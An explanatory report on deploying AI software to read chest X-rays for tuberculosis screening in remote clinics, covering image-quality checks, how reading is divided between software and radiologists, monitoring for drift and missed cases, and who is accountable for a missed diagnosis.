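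The draft is hard to reconcile with Genki, which WHO approved for TB screening in 2025 and which can read photographs. But WHO's recommendation covers "digital chest X-rays", so a programme that uses Genki on photographed film goes beyond it. The Ho Chi Minh City study provides reasonable support for doing so where the alternative is an inexpert reader or no reading. It doesn't justify applying one threshold to both photographs and DICOM files, or photographing a film when the clinic could send the original file.

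A DICOM file can still contain a poor image, because the picture may be compressed or blurred, or the chest badly positioned. The draft therefore also says that the software should detect images too poor to interpret and notify the user. Manufacturers must show that it can recognise poor quality in all or part of an image. They must also test how it handles data-entry mistakes, such as an age outside the approved range, and include a warning about poor images in the instructions.

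These checks are meant to support a radiographer, the person trained to take X-rays. The draft assumes that the radiographer operates the machine, judges whether the image is adequate, and recognises foreign objects and medical implants. It allows the software to replace only the radiologist.

The assumption holds in the remote clinics that have a radiographer. Others have a nurse or a community worker with brief training, like the man who X-rayed patients in Boniaba. If that person hasn't learned to recognise a bad image, the automatic check is the only safeguard before the AI scores the image. A central radiographer could also check the images, but the patient may be hours from the clinic by the time a reply arrives.

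### How good are the automatic checks?

A rejection rate doesn't show what happens to poor images. The 10% rate in Maputo could include poor images that the software rightly rejected, good images that it wrongly rejected, and files that never arrived. Ruano Camps and colleagues had no separate quality control to tell these apart.

Like a TB reader, a quality check misses some problems and raises some false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unusable. A check that catches 80 of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 good images will reject 125 in total. More than a third of the rejected images (45) are fine, and 20 unusable ones still get an ordinary-looking score. A stricter check would catch more of those 20 but make more patients repeat X-rays unnecessarily.

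A programme can measure how often the software accepts poor images and rejects usable ones by asking a radiographer to grade a random sample of accepted and rejected images without seeing the software's decisions. Before buying, it should ask the manufacturer for the same figures, broken down by type of fault, because software that detects blur may still miss an image that cuts off the top of a lung. Software that checks only the image can't detect that it belongs to another patient.

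The message should also tell an untrained operator what to change, for example "lower part of left lung missing" rather than just "invalid". *Bridging the analog divide* suggests that developers build in checks of image quality and positioning that prompt the user to take another image. In a remote clinic, these checks should run on the clinic's own computer so that a lost connection doesn't delay them until the patient has left.

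### Repeating the image while the patient is there

The operator should look at every image before the patient leaves the room. Someone who can't interpret an X-ray can still learn to check a few things:

- The name and age on the screen belong to the person in the room.
- Both lungs are fully visible, from above the collarbones down to the bottom corners.
- The inner ends of the collarbones are equally far from the spine. If they aren't, the patient was standing at an angle.
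- Nine or ten ribs show above the diaphragm, counted at the back, which means that the patient took a deep breath.
- The edges of the ribs and diaphragm are sharp, and no jewellery, clothing or hair covers the lungs.

It is best to decide whether an X-ray needs repeating before looking at the AI's score. An operator who sees the score first may repeat only the X-rays with surprising scores. If a clinic repeats X-rays that score just above the threshold and keeps the lower score, it has in effect raised its threshold.

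The right response depends on the fault. If the upload failed, staff should resend the stored file, because a new X-ray would expose the patient to needless radiation. If the film is good but the photograph of it is bad, staff only need to photograph it again. The instructions in the 2024 comparison were to put the film on a light box in a dark room, switch off the flash, hold the phone parallel to the film and keep the top and bottom of the lungs in view.

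If the X-ray itself is bad, the operator should correct the cause and then repeat the X-ray once. The extra dose from one chest X-ray is small, but a second attempt with the same mistake is pointless. The operator can't fix some problems. WHO mentions extreme obesity and a severely deformed chest as conditions that can prevent a clear view of the lungs.

When the second attempt also fails, the safest course is to ask for sputum, as if the score had been above the threshold. If a clinic X-rays 40 people a day and 10% of them have images that fail twice, this adds four sputum samples a day, which a four-module GeneXpert machine can probably handle. A clinic with less laboratory capacity could give priority to people with symptoms, HIV or a family member with TB, and ask the others to return for another X-ray.

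At the end of each day, someone should compare the list of people X-rayed with the list of scores. If 40 people had an X-ray and the system shows 38 scores, two patients are still waiting for a reading and may believe their lungs are clear.

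## How should the work be divided between the software, a central radiologist and the clinic?

The best time to ask a patient for sputum is while they are still at the clinic. Software can return a result in time, but a central radiologist often can't. A programme that has both must decide which images the radiologist reads, and whether the radiologist can cancel a sputum test when the software's score is high.

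### Five ways to share the reading

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements using X-rays from 93,319 patients in Yichang, central China. The patients had come with symptoms to 7 county hospitals and 32 township health centres between 2022 and 2024. The researchers ran the stored images through JF CXR-1 version 2 and looked up the radiologist's original reports. China's TB surveillance system listed 273 of the patients as having laboratory-confirmed TB.

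| Who decides | X-rays a radiologist reads | People flagged | Confirmed cases among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 93,319 | 679 | 70 (25.6%) | 10.3% |
| Software alone | 0 | 13,515 | 229 (83.9%) | 1.7% |
| Either can flag | 93,319 | 13,556 | 229 (83.9%) | 1.7% |
| Both must flag | 93,319 | 638 | 70 (25.6%) | 11.0% |
| Radiologist reviews what the software flags | 13,515 | Depends on the review | 70 to 229 | Depends on the review |

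The software flagged all 70 cases the radiologists had reported as TB, and another 159 cases. Having a radiologist read every image as well added 41 flags but no confirmed cases. Neither the software nor the radiologists flagged the other 44 people with TB, so none of the five arrangements would have found them.

The last arrangement cuts the radiologists' reading by 85.5%, but it may find no more cases than requiring both the software and the radiologist to flag an X-ray. The radiologists had already seen the 159 extra X-rays once and had not reported TB. If they judged them the same way again, they would dismiss all 159, and the programme would find the same 70 cases as before. It would find all 229 only if the radiologists accepted the software's flag on every one of the 159.

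The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A radiologist who knows that the software flagged an image may look harder at it, and would have more time to do so with only a seventh as many images to read. But about 98 of every 100 flagged patients had no confirmed TB, so a reviewer would soon get used to disagreeing with the software. If the radiologists changed their minds about half of the 159, the programme would find about 150 cases (55%).

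It is safer to select people for sputum testing by the software's score, and to let the radiologist add people but not remove them. In Yichang this would have meant 13,515 sputum tests over three years, an average of about two a week at each facility. That is 59 tests for each known case, or about $770 per case if a test costs $13.

A programme that can't afford so many tests could take sputum automatically from only the highest-scoring people and let radiologists decide about the other flagged images. In Yichang, 4,618 people scored above 0.75, including 189 of the confirmed cases, or one case for every 24 people. The other 8,897 flagged images included 40 cases. Even if radiologists dismissed all 40, the programme would find 189 cases instead of 70. Jiang and colleagues suggest that radiologists review the highest-scoring images first. This would speed up the most urgent reports, but a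 radiologist could still dismiss a true case.

### How far to trust the Yichang figures

The radiologists probably contributed more than the 25.6% figure suggests. The researchers counted a report as positive only if its conclusion used a term such as "tuberculosis". A radiologist who wrote "infection" and recommended further tests would be counted as missing the case, even if that advice led to the diagnosis. The low figure is still credible, because local radiologists in Zhongmu County found only about a third of the X-rays that an expert panel called TB.

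The 83.9% covers only patients whom doctors diagnosed, so it isn't the software's sensitivity either (verification bias again). The positive predictive value of 1.7% is probably too low, since some of the apparent false alarms may have been people with undiagnosed TB.

The researchers also left out patients diagnosed more than six months after the X-ray, who may have had the faintest signs. When they extended the limit to nine months, the software's share fell slightly, to 81.8%.

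The study was retrospective, so no doctor saw the software's result and no patient had a test because of it. The manufacturer helped fund the work and provided technical support, but the paper states that the funders had no role in the design or analysis.

The software flagged 209 of the 241 people with TB at township health centres (86.7%), but only 20 of the 32 at county hospitals (62.5%). This is encouraging for remote clinics, but Jiang and colleagues suspect that rural patients seek care later, when the disease is more obvious on an X-ray. If they are right, the gap would shrink once township clinics began finding people earlier.

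### When staff disagree with the score

When the Tondo project in Manila introduced CAD4TB, its radiologists stopped deciding who needed a sputum test. They read only the X-rays that scored above the software's threshold, and those patients gave sputum even if the radiologist thought the X-ray was normal.

For *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight of the project's managers and staff in early 2023, along with local doctors, TB officials and people who had come for screening. The staff liked the change overall. Results came faster, the queue at the radiologists' station shrank, and the software produced records that staff had previously typed by hand.

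Some of the people who had made the referral decisions still felt responsible for the outcome and wanted the power to overrule the software. One wanted to test people who scored below the threshold if their X-rays looked suspicious, but wondered whether that would use too many resources.

A radiologist described the opposite problem. The project required a written report on every X-ray above the threshold, even those that looked normal, and the radiologist sometimes ticked the lesion the software had marked despite not believing it was there. The records then show agreement that never existed, which would mislead anyone who later used them to check the software. A better form would let the radiologist write "no abnormality seen" without stopping the sputum test.

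A programme could also reserve a few tests for people staff are worried about. With 30 samples a day, as in Tondo, reserving two or three would barely affect the threshold. The results would show how often the staff were right.

Staff also need training to use the software's output. Some staff in Tondo were puzzled when X-rays with almost identical scores, such as 94 and 95, had very different heat maps. The project taught them to base referrals on the score. Several of the researchers worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the project, so staff may have held back some criticism.

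### From a flag to a laboratory result

A correct flag helps a patient only if the clinic gets a sputum sample to a laboratory. The Delhi programme made this easy by holding 3,566 screening camps at schools, community halls and similar places in 349 slum areas. Staff collected sputum at the camps and sent it through an existing transport network. About 92% of the people the software flagged completed a molecular test.

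If the people who were not tested had TB as often as those who were, the programme missed about 79 cases at this step. The Pioneer does not report how many of the 877 confirmed patients started treatment, so more patients may have dropped out later.

The programme also missed some cases earlier on, but nobody knows how many. The Union, a lung health organisation that took part in the study, puts the prevalence of TB in Delhi at 747 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 1,260 of the 168,568 people screened would have had TB, about 380 more than the programme found. This comparison is rough, because TB may be more or less common among people who attend a camp in a slum than in the city as a whole.

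An average camp X-rayed 47 people and sent about five samples to a laboratory. Across the programme, this came to about 62 samples a day over the nine months, almost the full capacity of four GeneXpert machines with four modules each. If the programme had used a threshold that flagged 30% of people, the laboratories would have received up to 185 samples a day and needed about twelve such machines. A central service therefore has to plan its threshold, sample transport and laboratory capacity together. The Tondo project twice raised its threshold partly for this reason.

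Clinics can also save laboratory tests by doing a second quick test themselves. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches, applying both to each of 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa. In the first, everyone above a CAD4TB threshold had a sputum test. In the second, people with middling scores first had a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, and gave sputum only if their level was high.

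Together, the two approaches found 73 people with TB. The software alone found 69 of them. Adding the blood test reduced this to 60 and raised the cost per case from $5,454 to $7,486, so the extra test was poor value in these communities. The software's sensitivity cannot be calculated as 69 out of 73, because people whom both approaches cleared had no sputum test.

### Does a faster reading lead to faster treatment?

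In a Ugandan screening project, qXR typically gave a result within two minutes, according to *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB*. But a fast reading doesn't help much if the patient then waits weeks for the next step.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, describes a British trial that randomly assigned whether software would immediately prioritise X-rays requested by primary care doctors. Radiologists' reports came sooner, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without the software, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). Most of the delay probably came after the X-ray was read.

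A trial at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, provides useful evidence for TB, although it used a version of CAD4TB that the manufacturer has since replaced. The trial, reported in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 1,462 adults to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a chest X-ray read by the software. In the X-ray group, people whose X-rays scored 45 or more had an Xpert test at the clinic.

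| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment before day 56 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days until treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment the same day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Had undiagnosed or untreated TB at day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |

People in the X-ray group started TB treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those in usual care (1.04 to 7.87). The range is wide because few participants had TB. The trial did not show that the X-rays reduced deaths or the number of people with untreated TB, but it was too small to rule out either benefit.

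The trial also tested several changes at once. Patients in the X-ray group had study staff to guide them, as well as an X-ray and a rapid Xpert test on site, while patients in usual care had an Xpert test only if a health worker asked for one. The trial therefore can't show how much of the faster treatment was due to the software. To find out, researchers would have to X-ray everyone and randomly assign who or what reads the images.

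Patients dropped out in Malawi too. Of the 497 people in the X-ray group, 448 (90%) had an X-ray with a software reading. The software flagged 305 of them, and 279 (91%) of those had an Xpert sputum test. All 12 who tested positive started treatment. If a clinic had the same losses and used software with 90% sensitivity, and people with TB dropped out as often as everyone else, only 74 of every 100 people with TB would be flagged and tested, and the sputum test would miss some of those.

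A trial under way in Yichang could show whether doctors change their minds when they see the software's result. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Screening for Improving Tuberculosis Diagnostic Yield*, the trial randomly assigns township health centres to work with or without the JF CXR-1 software. In the software group, the doctor reads the X-ray without the software, then sees its result and makes a final decision. The researchers record both the initial reading and the final decision, and measure the time to diagnosis. The trial started in September 2025 and aims to recruit 22,000 patients, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder.

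This should help settle whether review finds closer to 70 or 229 of the cases in the earlier study. It won't show whether a radiologist can safely skip the images the software clears, because the doctors still read every image.

The Ugandan project belongs to a randomised trial that counts how many people start treatment. The trial compares mobile X-ray units near health centres with units in other public places, but both groups use the software. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a stepped-wedge trial in Brazil, in which groups of clinics switch to the software at different times, in random order.

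Before-and-after comparisons can look more impressive than these trials. Three public health facilities in Chhattisgarh, India, ran qXR on every chest X-ray of patients over 15, whatever the reason for taking it. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* reports that recorded TB cases rose by 80% compared with the same months a year earlier. The software probably contributed, since 162 of the 363 people it flagged turned out to have TB. But the study had no comparison facilities, so other changes between the two years could explain part of the rise.

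### Working through a lost connection

In the Malawi trial, the software ran on a computer at the clinic and a radiologist read the images remotely. With this arrangement, an internet failure delays the radiologist's report but not the sputum sample. If both the software and the radiologist are remote, a failure stops all the reading, and the clinic needs a rule for outages. It could take sputum at once from everyone with symptoms, store the other images, and write down a phone number for each patient still waiting.

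Calling people back is a poor substitute for testing them on the spot, because some will not return, and a named person has to make the calls. The Stop TB Partnership supported a project in informal settlements where health workers received a text message reminding them to contact each person whose X-ray the software had flagged. A central service could repeat the message until the clinic records a sputum result.

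Power cuts are harder to work around, because the X-ray machine, the computer and the GeneXpert all need electricity. A battery can keep a portable X-ray machine and a laptop running, but the clinic may still have to send its samples elsewhere for testing.

### The cost of a distant radiologist

Harold Chiu, Bryan Lao and Gloanne Adolor of Ateneo de Manila University modelled the cost of both kinds of reading for rural clinics in the Philippines. Khusainov reports their results for 1,000 people with suspected TB.

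| | Software | Radiologist, on site or remote |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | 877,330 pesos | 1,142,230 pesos |
| Cases correctly flagged | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| False alarms | 286 | 454 |

Using the software costs 23% less than using a radiologist, partly because fewer false alarms mean fewer GeneXpert tests. But the saving disappears if a radiologist charges 300 pesos or less per X-ray, or if the calculation uses other estimates of the software's accuracy, based on data from the Philippines. A programme should therefore get a price from a remote reading service and test the software on local patients before it counts on saving money.

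The radiologists in the model also differ greatly from those in Yichang. They flag about 543 of every 1,000 people and find nearly as many cases as the software, while those in Yichang flagged 7 of every 1,000 and reported TB in only a quarter of the confirmed cases. Some of this difference arises because the model covers only people with suspected TB. Replacing the Yichang radiologists with software would make the laboratory bill much larger, because the software flagged 145 of every 1,000, but it would also find three times as many of the known cases.

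The modellers counted the cost of the software, the radiologists and the GeneXpert tests, but not the benefit of a radiologist noticing a tumour.

### Diseases the software isn't looking for

In Tondo, no radiologist looked at the X-rays of people who had no symptoms and scored below the threshold, so a lung tumour could go unnoticed if the X-ray had a low TB score. Some people there thought that the screening covered everything. One man told the interviewers that because the system was computerised, "it can detect all your diseases".

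Whether this is a loss depends on what the software replaces. In Tondo, radiologists had previously read every image, so the change removed a chance to find other diseases. At a clinic where nobody read the X-rays before, no such chance is lost, but a patient may still believe that their whole chest is healthy and ignore a worsening cough.

People with a high score and a negative sputum test also need attention. There were 15,989 of them in Delhi, about 18 for every confirmed case. Some will have pneumonia, cancer or old scars, and a few will have TB that the test missed. MacPherson and colleagues warn that programmes need a clear plan for these patients. Their own trial had no plan beyond sending them back to the clinic's usual staff.

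Reading these X-rays is probably the best use of a central radiologist's time. It takes no more reading than reviewing every flagged image before the sputum test, and the radiologist can't mistakenly cancel the test of someone with TB. The report can take a day or two without delaying the TB result, though a suspected cancer would still justify an urgent call to the clinic.

In Malawi, the remote radiologist also read the X-rays with low scores, and the team phoned patients whose images showed something abnormal. Few programmes have enough radiologists to do this.

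A second program could take over some of the work. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) tested a pair of programs in Zambia, one for TB and one for chest abnormalities in general. A clinic could send the radiologist any image that scores low for TB but high for abnormalities in general. The proposal from Abu Dhabi to let software report normal X-rays by itself also depends on a program that checks for more than TB.

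Such a program needs its own threshold and adds its own false alarms. If 20 clinics each X-ray 40 people a day and the second program picks out 10% of the images, the radiologist has 80 more to read every day. The TB programme also needs somewhere to send people with suspected cancer or heart disease, since a report is of little use to a patient who can't get a scan or treatment.

If only the TB software has read the image, the result slip shouldn't say "normal", especially as some people in Tondo wanted to show their results to an employer as proof of health. It could say, "No sign of TB on this X-ray. Nobody has checked it for other diseases. Come back if you have a cough that doesn't go away."

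## How would anyone notice that the central reader is making mistakes?

One radiologist may overlook small shadows behind the heart while another calls every old scar TB, but clinics that use the same program all get the same mistakes. Suppose 20 clinics each see 5 people a year whose TB lies behind the heart. If every clinic has its own radiologist and half of the radiologists recognise this pattern, they find about 50 of the 100 people. If the clinics all use software that doesn't recognise it, they find none. The software may still be as accurate as the radiologists overall, but it repeatedly makes errors on the same kind of patient.

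A second reading by the same software doesn't help. If two readers each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, they both miss the same case only 1% of the time, but the same program run twice on the same image still misses 10%. If a patient seeks a second opinion at another clinic in the network, the same software reads the new X-ray.

A bad update or a mistyped threshold on a central server affects every clinic at once. If 20 clinics each X-ray 40 people a day, a fault that lasts ten working days affects 8,000 people. If 1 in 200 of them has TB and the fault lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70%, 8 more people go home undiagnosed.

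On the other hand, a single program is consistent. In *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software for interpreting chest X-ray*, Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023) collected the experience of users in nine countries with a lot of TB, and they point out that tiredness, stress and lapses of concentration don't affect the software. Scott and colleagues list disagreement among radiologists as a limitation of chest X-rays, along with radiologists sometimes disagreeing with their own earlier readings. A clinic that sends every image to one distant radiologist also depends on a single reader, who can get tired.

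Software errors are also easier to correct once they are found. The manufacturer can fix the program for every clinic at once, although offline laptops may get the update weeks later. If the service has kept its images, it can run the corrected software on all 8,000 old X-rays and call back the people who now score above the threshold. A radiologist would need weeks to reread that many.

### Drift and silent failure

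Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the patients and X-ray machines change, which is called drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) lists new scanners, changes in how staff take images and changes in how common a disease is as possible causes. A TB programme could cause drift by buying a different portable machine, or by moving from screening clinic patients to screening whole communities, where more of the disease is early and faint on X-ray.

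Erwin John Carpio, a radiologist who has studied TB software in remote provinces of the Philippines, worries that nobody will notice the software's mistakes. "They fail silently," he told NPR. "They don't tell you that they're making a mistake." Unlike a broken X-ray machine, which stops producing images, software whose sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70% still returns a score and a heat map within seconds.

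Developers can reduce the problem by having the software pass difficult images to a person. Creswell and colleagues describe cloud systems that let a central radiologist give a second opinion on complicated cases. This helps most with scores near the threshold, but it doesn't help when the software gives an X-ray with TB a score of 0.03, because the clinic sees the same low number it sees for healthy people.

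### Why missed cases are hard to see

A false alarm is usually discovered within days, when the sputum test comes back negative. When the software misses a case, the patient goes home without a test. If they become seriously ill months later, the hospital that diagnoses them may not know that they were screened.

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 50 of them with TB, the programme would notice little if sensitivity fell and specificity stayed at 70%.

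| | 90% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 3,030 | 3,020 |
| Cases found | 45 | 35 |
| People cleared | 6,970 | 6,980 |
| Cases among the people cleared | 5 | 15 |
| Cases expected in a sample of 1,000 cleared people | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Missed cases triple, but the clinics flag only 10 fewer people. The laboratory finds 35 cases instead of 45, a drop that could easily be due to chance or a slightly healthier group of patients.

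The programme could test some of the people whom the software cleared, but a sample of 1,000 would not reliably distinguish 90% sensitivity from 70%. The sample would contain no cases almost half the time at 90% sensitivity, and about one time in ten at 70%. It would contain exactly one case more than a third of the time at 90% and a quarter of the time at 70%, so finding one case would be almost no help in distinguishing the two. At $13 a test, the sample would cost $13,000. Testing 5,000 cleared people would be more informative, with about 4 cases expected at 90% sensitivity and 11 at 70%, but it would cost $65,000. Sputum tests also miss some cases, so the number detected would be lower.

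Testing the system on stored X-rays from people known to have TB gives a much clearer answer. Out of 200 such images, the system should flag about 180 if its sensitivity is 90% and about 140 if it is 70%. Chance might change either figure by ten or so, but the two results would still be easy to tell apart. The test needs so few images because every one comes from someone with TB. However, it measures sensitivity only for images like those in the set.

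### Which checks find which faults

The table shows roughly what five kinds of check can reveal. "Slowly" means the check would probably need months of results.

| Fault | Known-case set | Flag rates | Expert rereading | Sputum tests on cleared people | Second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update lowers all scores | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Slowly | Yes |
| One clinic's new machine makes lungs look paler | No | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
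| The software has always missed one visible form of TB | If the set includes it | No | Slowly | Slowly | Sometimes |
| The disease doesn't show on the X-ray | No | No | No | Slowly | No |

Testing the system on a set of known cases is the quickest way to find a faulty update or setting. The same version should give a stored image the same score every time, so any difference means something in the system has changed. Codlin and colleagues used such a set when they found the jump in scores between two versions of Lunit's software. The set should also include people without TB, so that the programme can detect a rise in false alarms.

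Because the stored images never change, they can't reveal a drop in the software's accuracy on new X-rays. The software could flag 180 of the stored images every week while reading images from a new machine at one clinic badly. The programme therefore has to keep adding recent X-rays from each type of machine to the set.

A programme also has to be careful about where the cases in its test set come from. A set of its own confirmed patients would have verification bias, because the software has already flagged most of them. Patients tested for another reason, such as their symptoms, make a fairer set. Creswell and colleagues say that programmes urgently need a reliable open set for comparing products. A programme should still keep a private one, because manufacturers could train their software on public images.

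Tracking the share of people flagged at each clinic costs almost nothing. The Stop TB Partnership's guide lists it among the things to monitor, along with the share of flagged people whose confirmatory test is positive. A programme can set limits around the normal range and investigate when a clinic's share falls outside them. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology and What Challenges Do They Face?* (2025) describes this method, which is borrowed from factories.

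Suppose a clinic X-rays 200 people a week and usually flags 30% of them, or 60 people. The number will vary by chance, but in most weeks it will be between about 47 and 73. If a new machine raises the rate to 40%, the clinic will flag about 80 people, and the programme will probably notice in the first week. If only that clinic's rate jumps, the cause is probably its machine, staff or patients. If every clinic's rate jumps on the same day, the programme should check for a software update or a changed threshold.

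Flag rates reveal only changes, so they can't identify software that has performed poorly from the start. They are also a poor measure of sensitivity where TB is rare, because almost no one flagged has TB.

### What an expert's second look can find

*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) recommends that a qualified person reread a selection of cases at set intervals, without help from the software, and compare the results. The guide covers software that reads tissue samples, but the same check would suit X-rays. The radiologist should get a mixture of flagged and cleared images without the scores, because someone who knows that the software has cleared every image may stop looking carefully.

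An expert who rereads the X-rays can find patterns that the statistics don't show, such as the software repeatedly missing shadows in the same part of the lung. But a sample of X-rays that the software cleared contains very few tuberculosis cases, and the expert will miss some of those.

An older project in Cameroon shows how much a full second reading can add. In 2015 and 2016, a local radiologist read X-rays from 681 adults with symptoms. The project then sent every image, whatever the radiologist had found, to a remote company, Teleradiology Solutions. Everyone also had an Xpert sputum test, which found TB in 15 people (Qin, Sander and colleagues, 2019, *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*).

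The local radiologist and the company each called 3 of these 15 X-rays normal, and 2 of the 3 were the same. The company caught one case that the local radiologist had missed, so 681 extra readings increased the number of cases found from 12 to 13. Without the sputum tests, both readers would have appeared to be right about the two patients they both cleared.

Of the five checks, only sputum tests on cleared people can find TB that doesn't show on an X-ray. A programme can reduce the cost by choosing whom to test. Creswell and colleagues suggest that, for a short period, a radiologist and the software both read every image, and the clinic takes sputum from anyone whose image either of them flags as abnormal. If none of the people flagged only by the radiologist have TB, the software is probably finding every case that the radiologist would. This comparison doesn't reveal cases that both miss.

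Some clinics already have useful test results for people who scored below the threshold. A project in remote parts of Nigeria gave an Xpert test to people with TB symptoms even if their CAD4TB score was below 60. The Stop TB Partnership's guide suggests lowering the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, if a considerable number of such people turn out to have TB. These tests add no cost if the programme would have done them anyway, but they can't show how many TB cases it misses among people without symptoms.

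### Would a second product catch the errors?

A second program from a different manufacturer can read every image without adding to a radiologist's work, and an expert can then examine the X-rays on which the two programs disagree. This comparison is especially useful for spotting a faulty update, because the two manufacturers are unlikely to make the same change on the same day.

A second AI product is less useful for finding missed cases, because different products often miss the same people. Qin and colleagues ran CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's software on X-rays from 109 people with TB in Nepal and Cameroon. With sensitivity set at about 95%, each product missed five people, including two whom all three missed. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have missed the same person in only about one in a hundred studies of this size.

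Adding either qXR or Lunit's software would have caught two of CAD4TB's five missed cases, and adding both would have caught three. These numbers are tiny and come from versions that the manufacturers have since replaced, but the overlap makes sense because another program can't find a sign of disease that isn't in the image. Every product missed two of the X-rays. Both radiologists who first read one of them called it normal, and so did a lung specialist with 31 years of experience.

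The second product has false alarms of its own. If the clinic takes sputum whenever either program flags an X-ray, the laboratory will have more samples to test. Sending only the disagreements to a radiologist avoids this, but the radiologist may dismiss some true cases.

### The CDC's model for checking radiologists

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has developed software to check human readers. About 550,000 immigrants and refugees apply to enter the United States each year, and local doctors abroad X-ray everyone aged 15 and over. Many screening sites check their own readings, but the CDC had no way to check readings across all the sites.

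Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep learning model for detecting signs of tuberculosis*, trained a model on 152,012 of these X-rays. They intended it mainly for quality control after radiologists have read the images, not for decisions about individual applicants. The CDC would run the model on a batch of X-rays and compare the number it flags as suggestive of TB with the number the site reported. A difference of more than about 10% would trigger a manual review, starting with the highest-scoring images that the site had called normal.

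In a test, the model's count was 2% below the radiologists' (between 8% below and 6% above). Using the model is a promising way to find a site that overlooks many abnormal X-rays, because it needs no new sputum tests and directs reviewers to the most suspicious images. The researchers wanted a further study with manual review before the CDC added the model to its checks.

However, matching totals can hide a lot of disagreement. A site and the model could each flag 50 X-rays in a batch of 1,000 but agree on only 30 of them, and the difference between their totals would still be zero. In Cameroon, the local radiologist called 498 X-rays normal and the remote company called 497 normal, but they disagreed about two of the people with TB. At a small site, the 10% limit would also cause many needless reviews, because 10% of 50 flags is only 5 X-rays.

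The model learned from radiologists' readings, and Lee and colleagues tested it against such readings rather than sputum results, so it may share the radiologists' blind spots. A TB programme could reverse the method by having a second product or a radiologist check the software's flags, but it should compare individual results as well as totals.

### Monitoring in practice

*Beyond overall accuracy* reports that WHO recommends ongoing monitoring alongside the software. The same NPR story reports that outside experts continually check the quality of the readings in Mali and other projects that the Global Fund supports, but it doesn't give the number of images they reread or the errors they found. It is therefore hard to judge how well these checks would detect a fall in sensitivity.

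Carpio says that such checks take "an entire team of experts", including a radiologist, a computer scientist, a data scientist and an AI engineer. This is a serious objection for a small project. Monitoring is still necessary even though, as supporters of the software reply, doctors make many mistakes too and many places have no radiologist to use instead. A central service can spread the cost of one team over many clinics. Once an expert has set up the checks, a technician can run known cases through the software or chart how often it flags X-rays.

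Luis and colleagues tested a more automated system on stored X-rays from two British hospital groups. Without needing the patients' true diagnoses, it looked for unusual images, tracked how often two commercial AI products reported each finding, and recorded how often human readers agreed with the products. It flagged 78 of 898 images at one site as unusual, and most of them had problems such as poor positioning.

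The system's charts of AI findings were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. For a TB programme that flags 30% of people, that is a rise to about 46% or a fall to about 18%. The charts gave a few warnings, but the researchers ran so many charts that some warnings may have been due to chance. At the other site, readers became more likely to accept the AI's output over ten sessions. They may have learned when to trust it or stopped checking it carefully. The study doesn't show which, because it didn't compare the readings with the patients' true diagnoses. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the system.

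The system in the test kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to retrieve one site's data after that and could no longer analyse its images or AI findings. A TB service should keep each image and score for much longer, along with the software version and threshold in use that day, because a missed patient may not get a diagnosis for months. It should also ask the manufacturer for a list of known defects, which WHO's draft specification requires manufacturers to submit.

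After their study in Maputo, Ruano Camps and colleagues called for a national monitoring system and regular recalibration against local patients' outcomes. A practical first step is to search the national TB register every month for people whom the software cleared in the past year. The search can't measure sensitivity exactly, because some of these people will have caught TB after the X-ray and some missed cases will never appear in the register. But a radiologist can re-examine the old X-ray of each person found. If the disease was already visible, the image belongs in the known-case set, to test whether the next version of the software makes the same mistake.

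## Who is answerable for a reading made by software?

A 40-year-old woman who feels well has a chest X-ray on a screening day at a remote clinic. The clinic uploads the image, and the software gives it a score of 0.26. This is below the programme's threshold of 0.30, so she goes home without giving sputum. No person reads the image. Seven months later she comes back, thin and coughing blood, and the laboratory finds advanced TB.

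The woman is invented, but any large service will have patients like her. If 20 clinics each X-ray 40 people a day for 250 days a year, they screen 200,000 people a year. If 1 in 200 has TB and the software has 90% sensitivity, it misses 100 of the 1,000 cases while working as the manufacturer promised. A missed case therefore doesn't prove that anyone did something wrong, so an investigator has to check the old image and the records.

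| What the investigator finds | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|
| An expert sees an obvious patch, and the software has missed others like it | The manufacturer |
| An update lowered the scores, and nobody reset the threshold | The central service, and the manufacturer if it gave no warning |
| A threshold of 0.20 would have caught her, but the programme chose 0.30 to save tests | The ministry or funder |
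| She mentioned a long-lasting cough, and the clinic's rules required a sputum test | The clinic |
| The image cuts off the top of one lung | The operator and whoever trained them |
| Even an expert sees nothing on the image | Possibly nobody |

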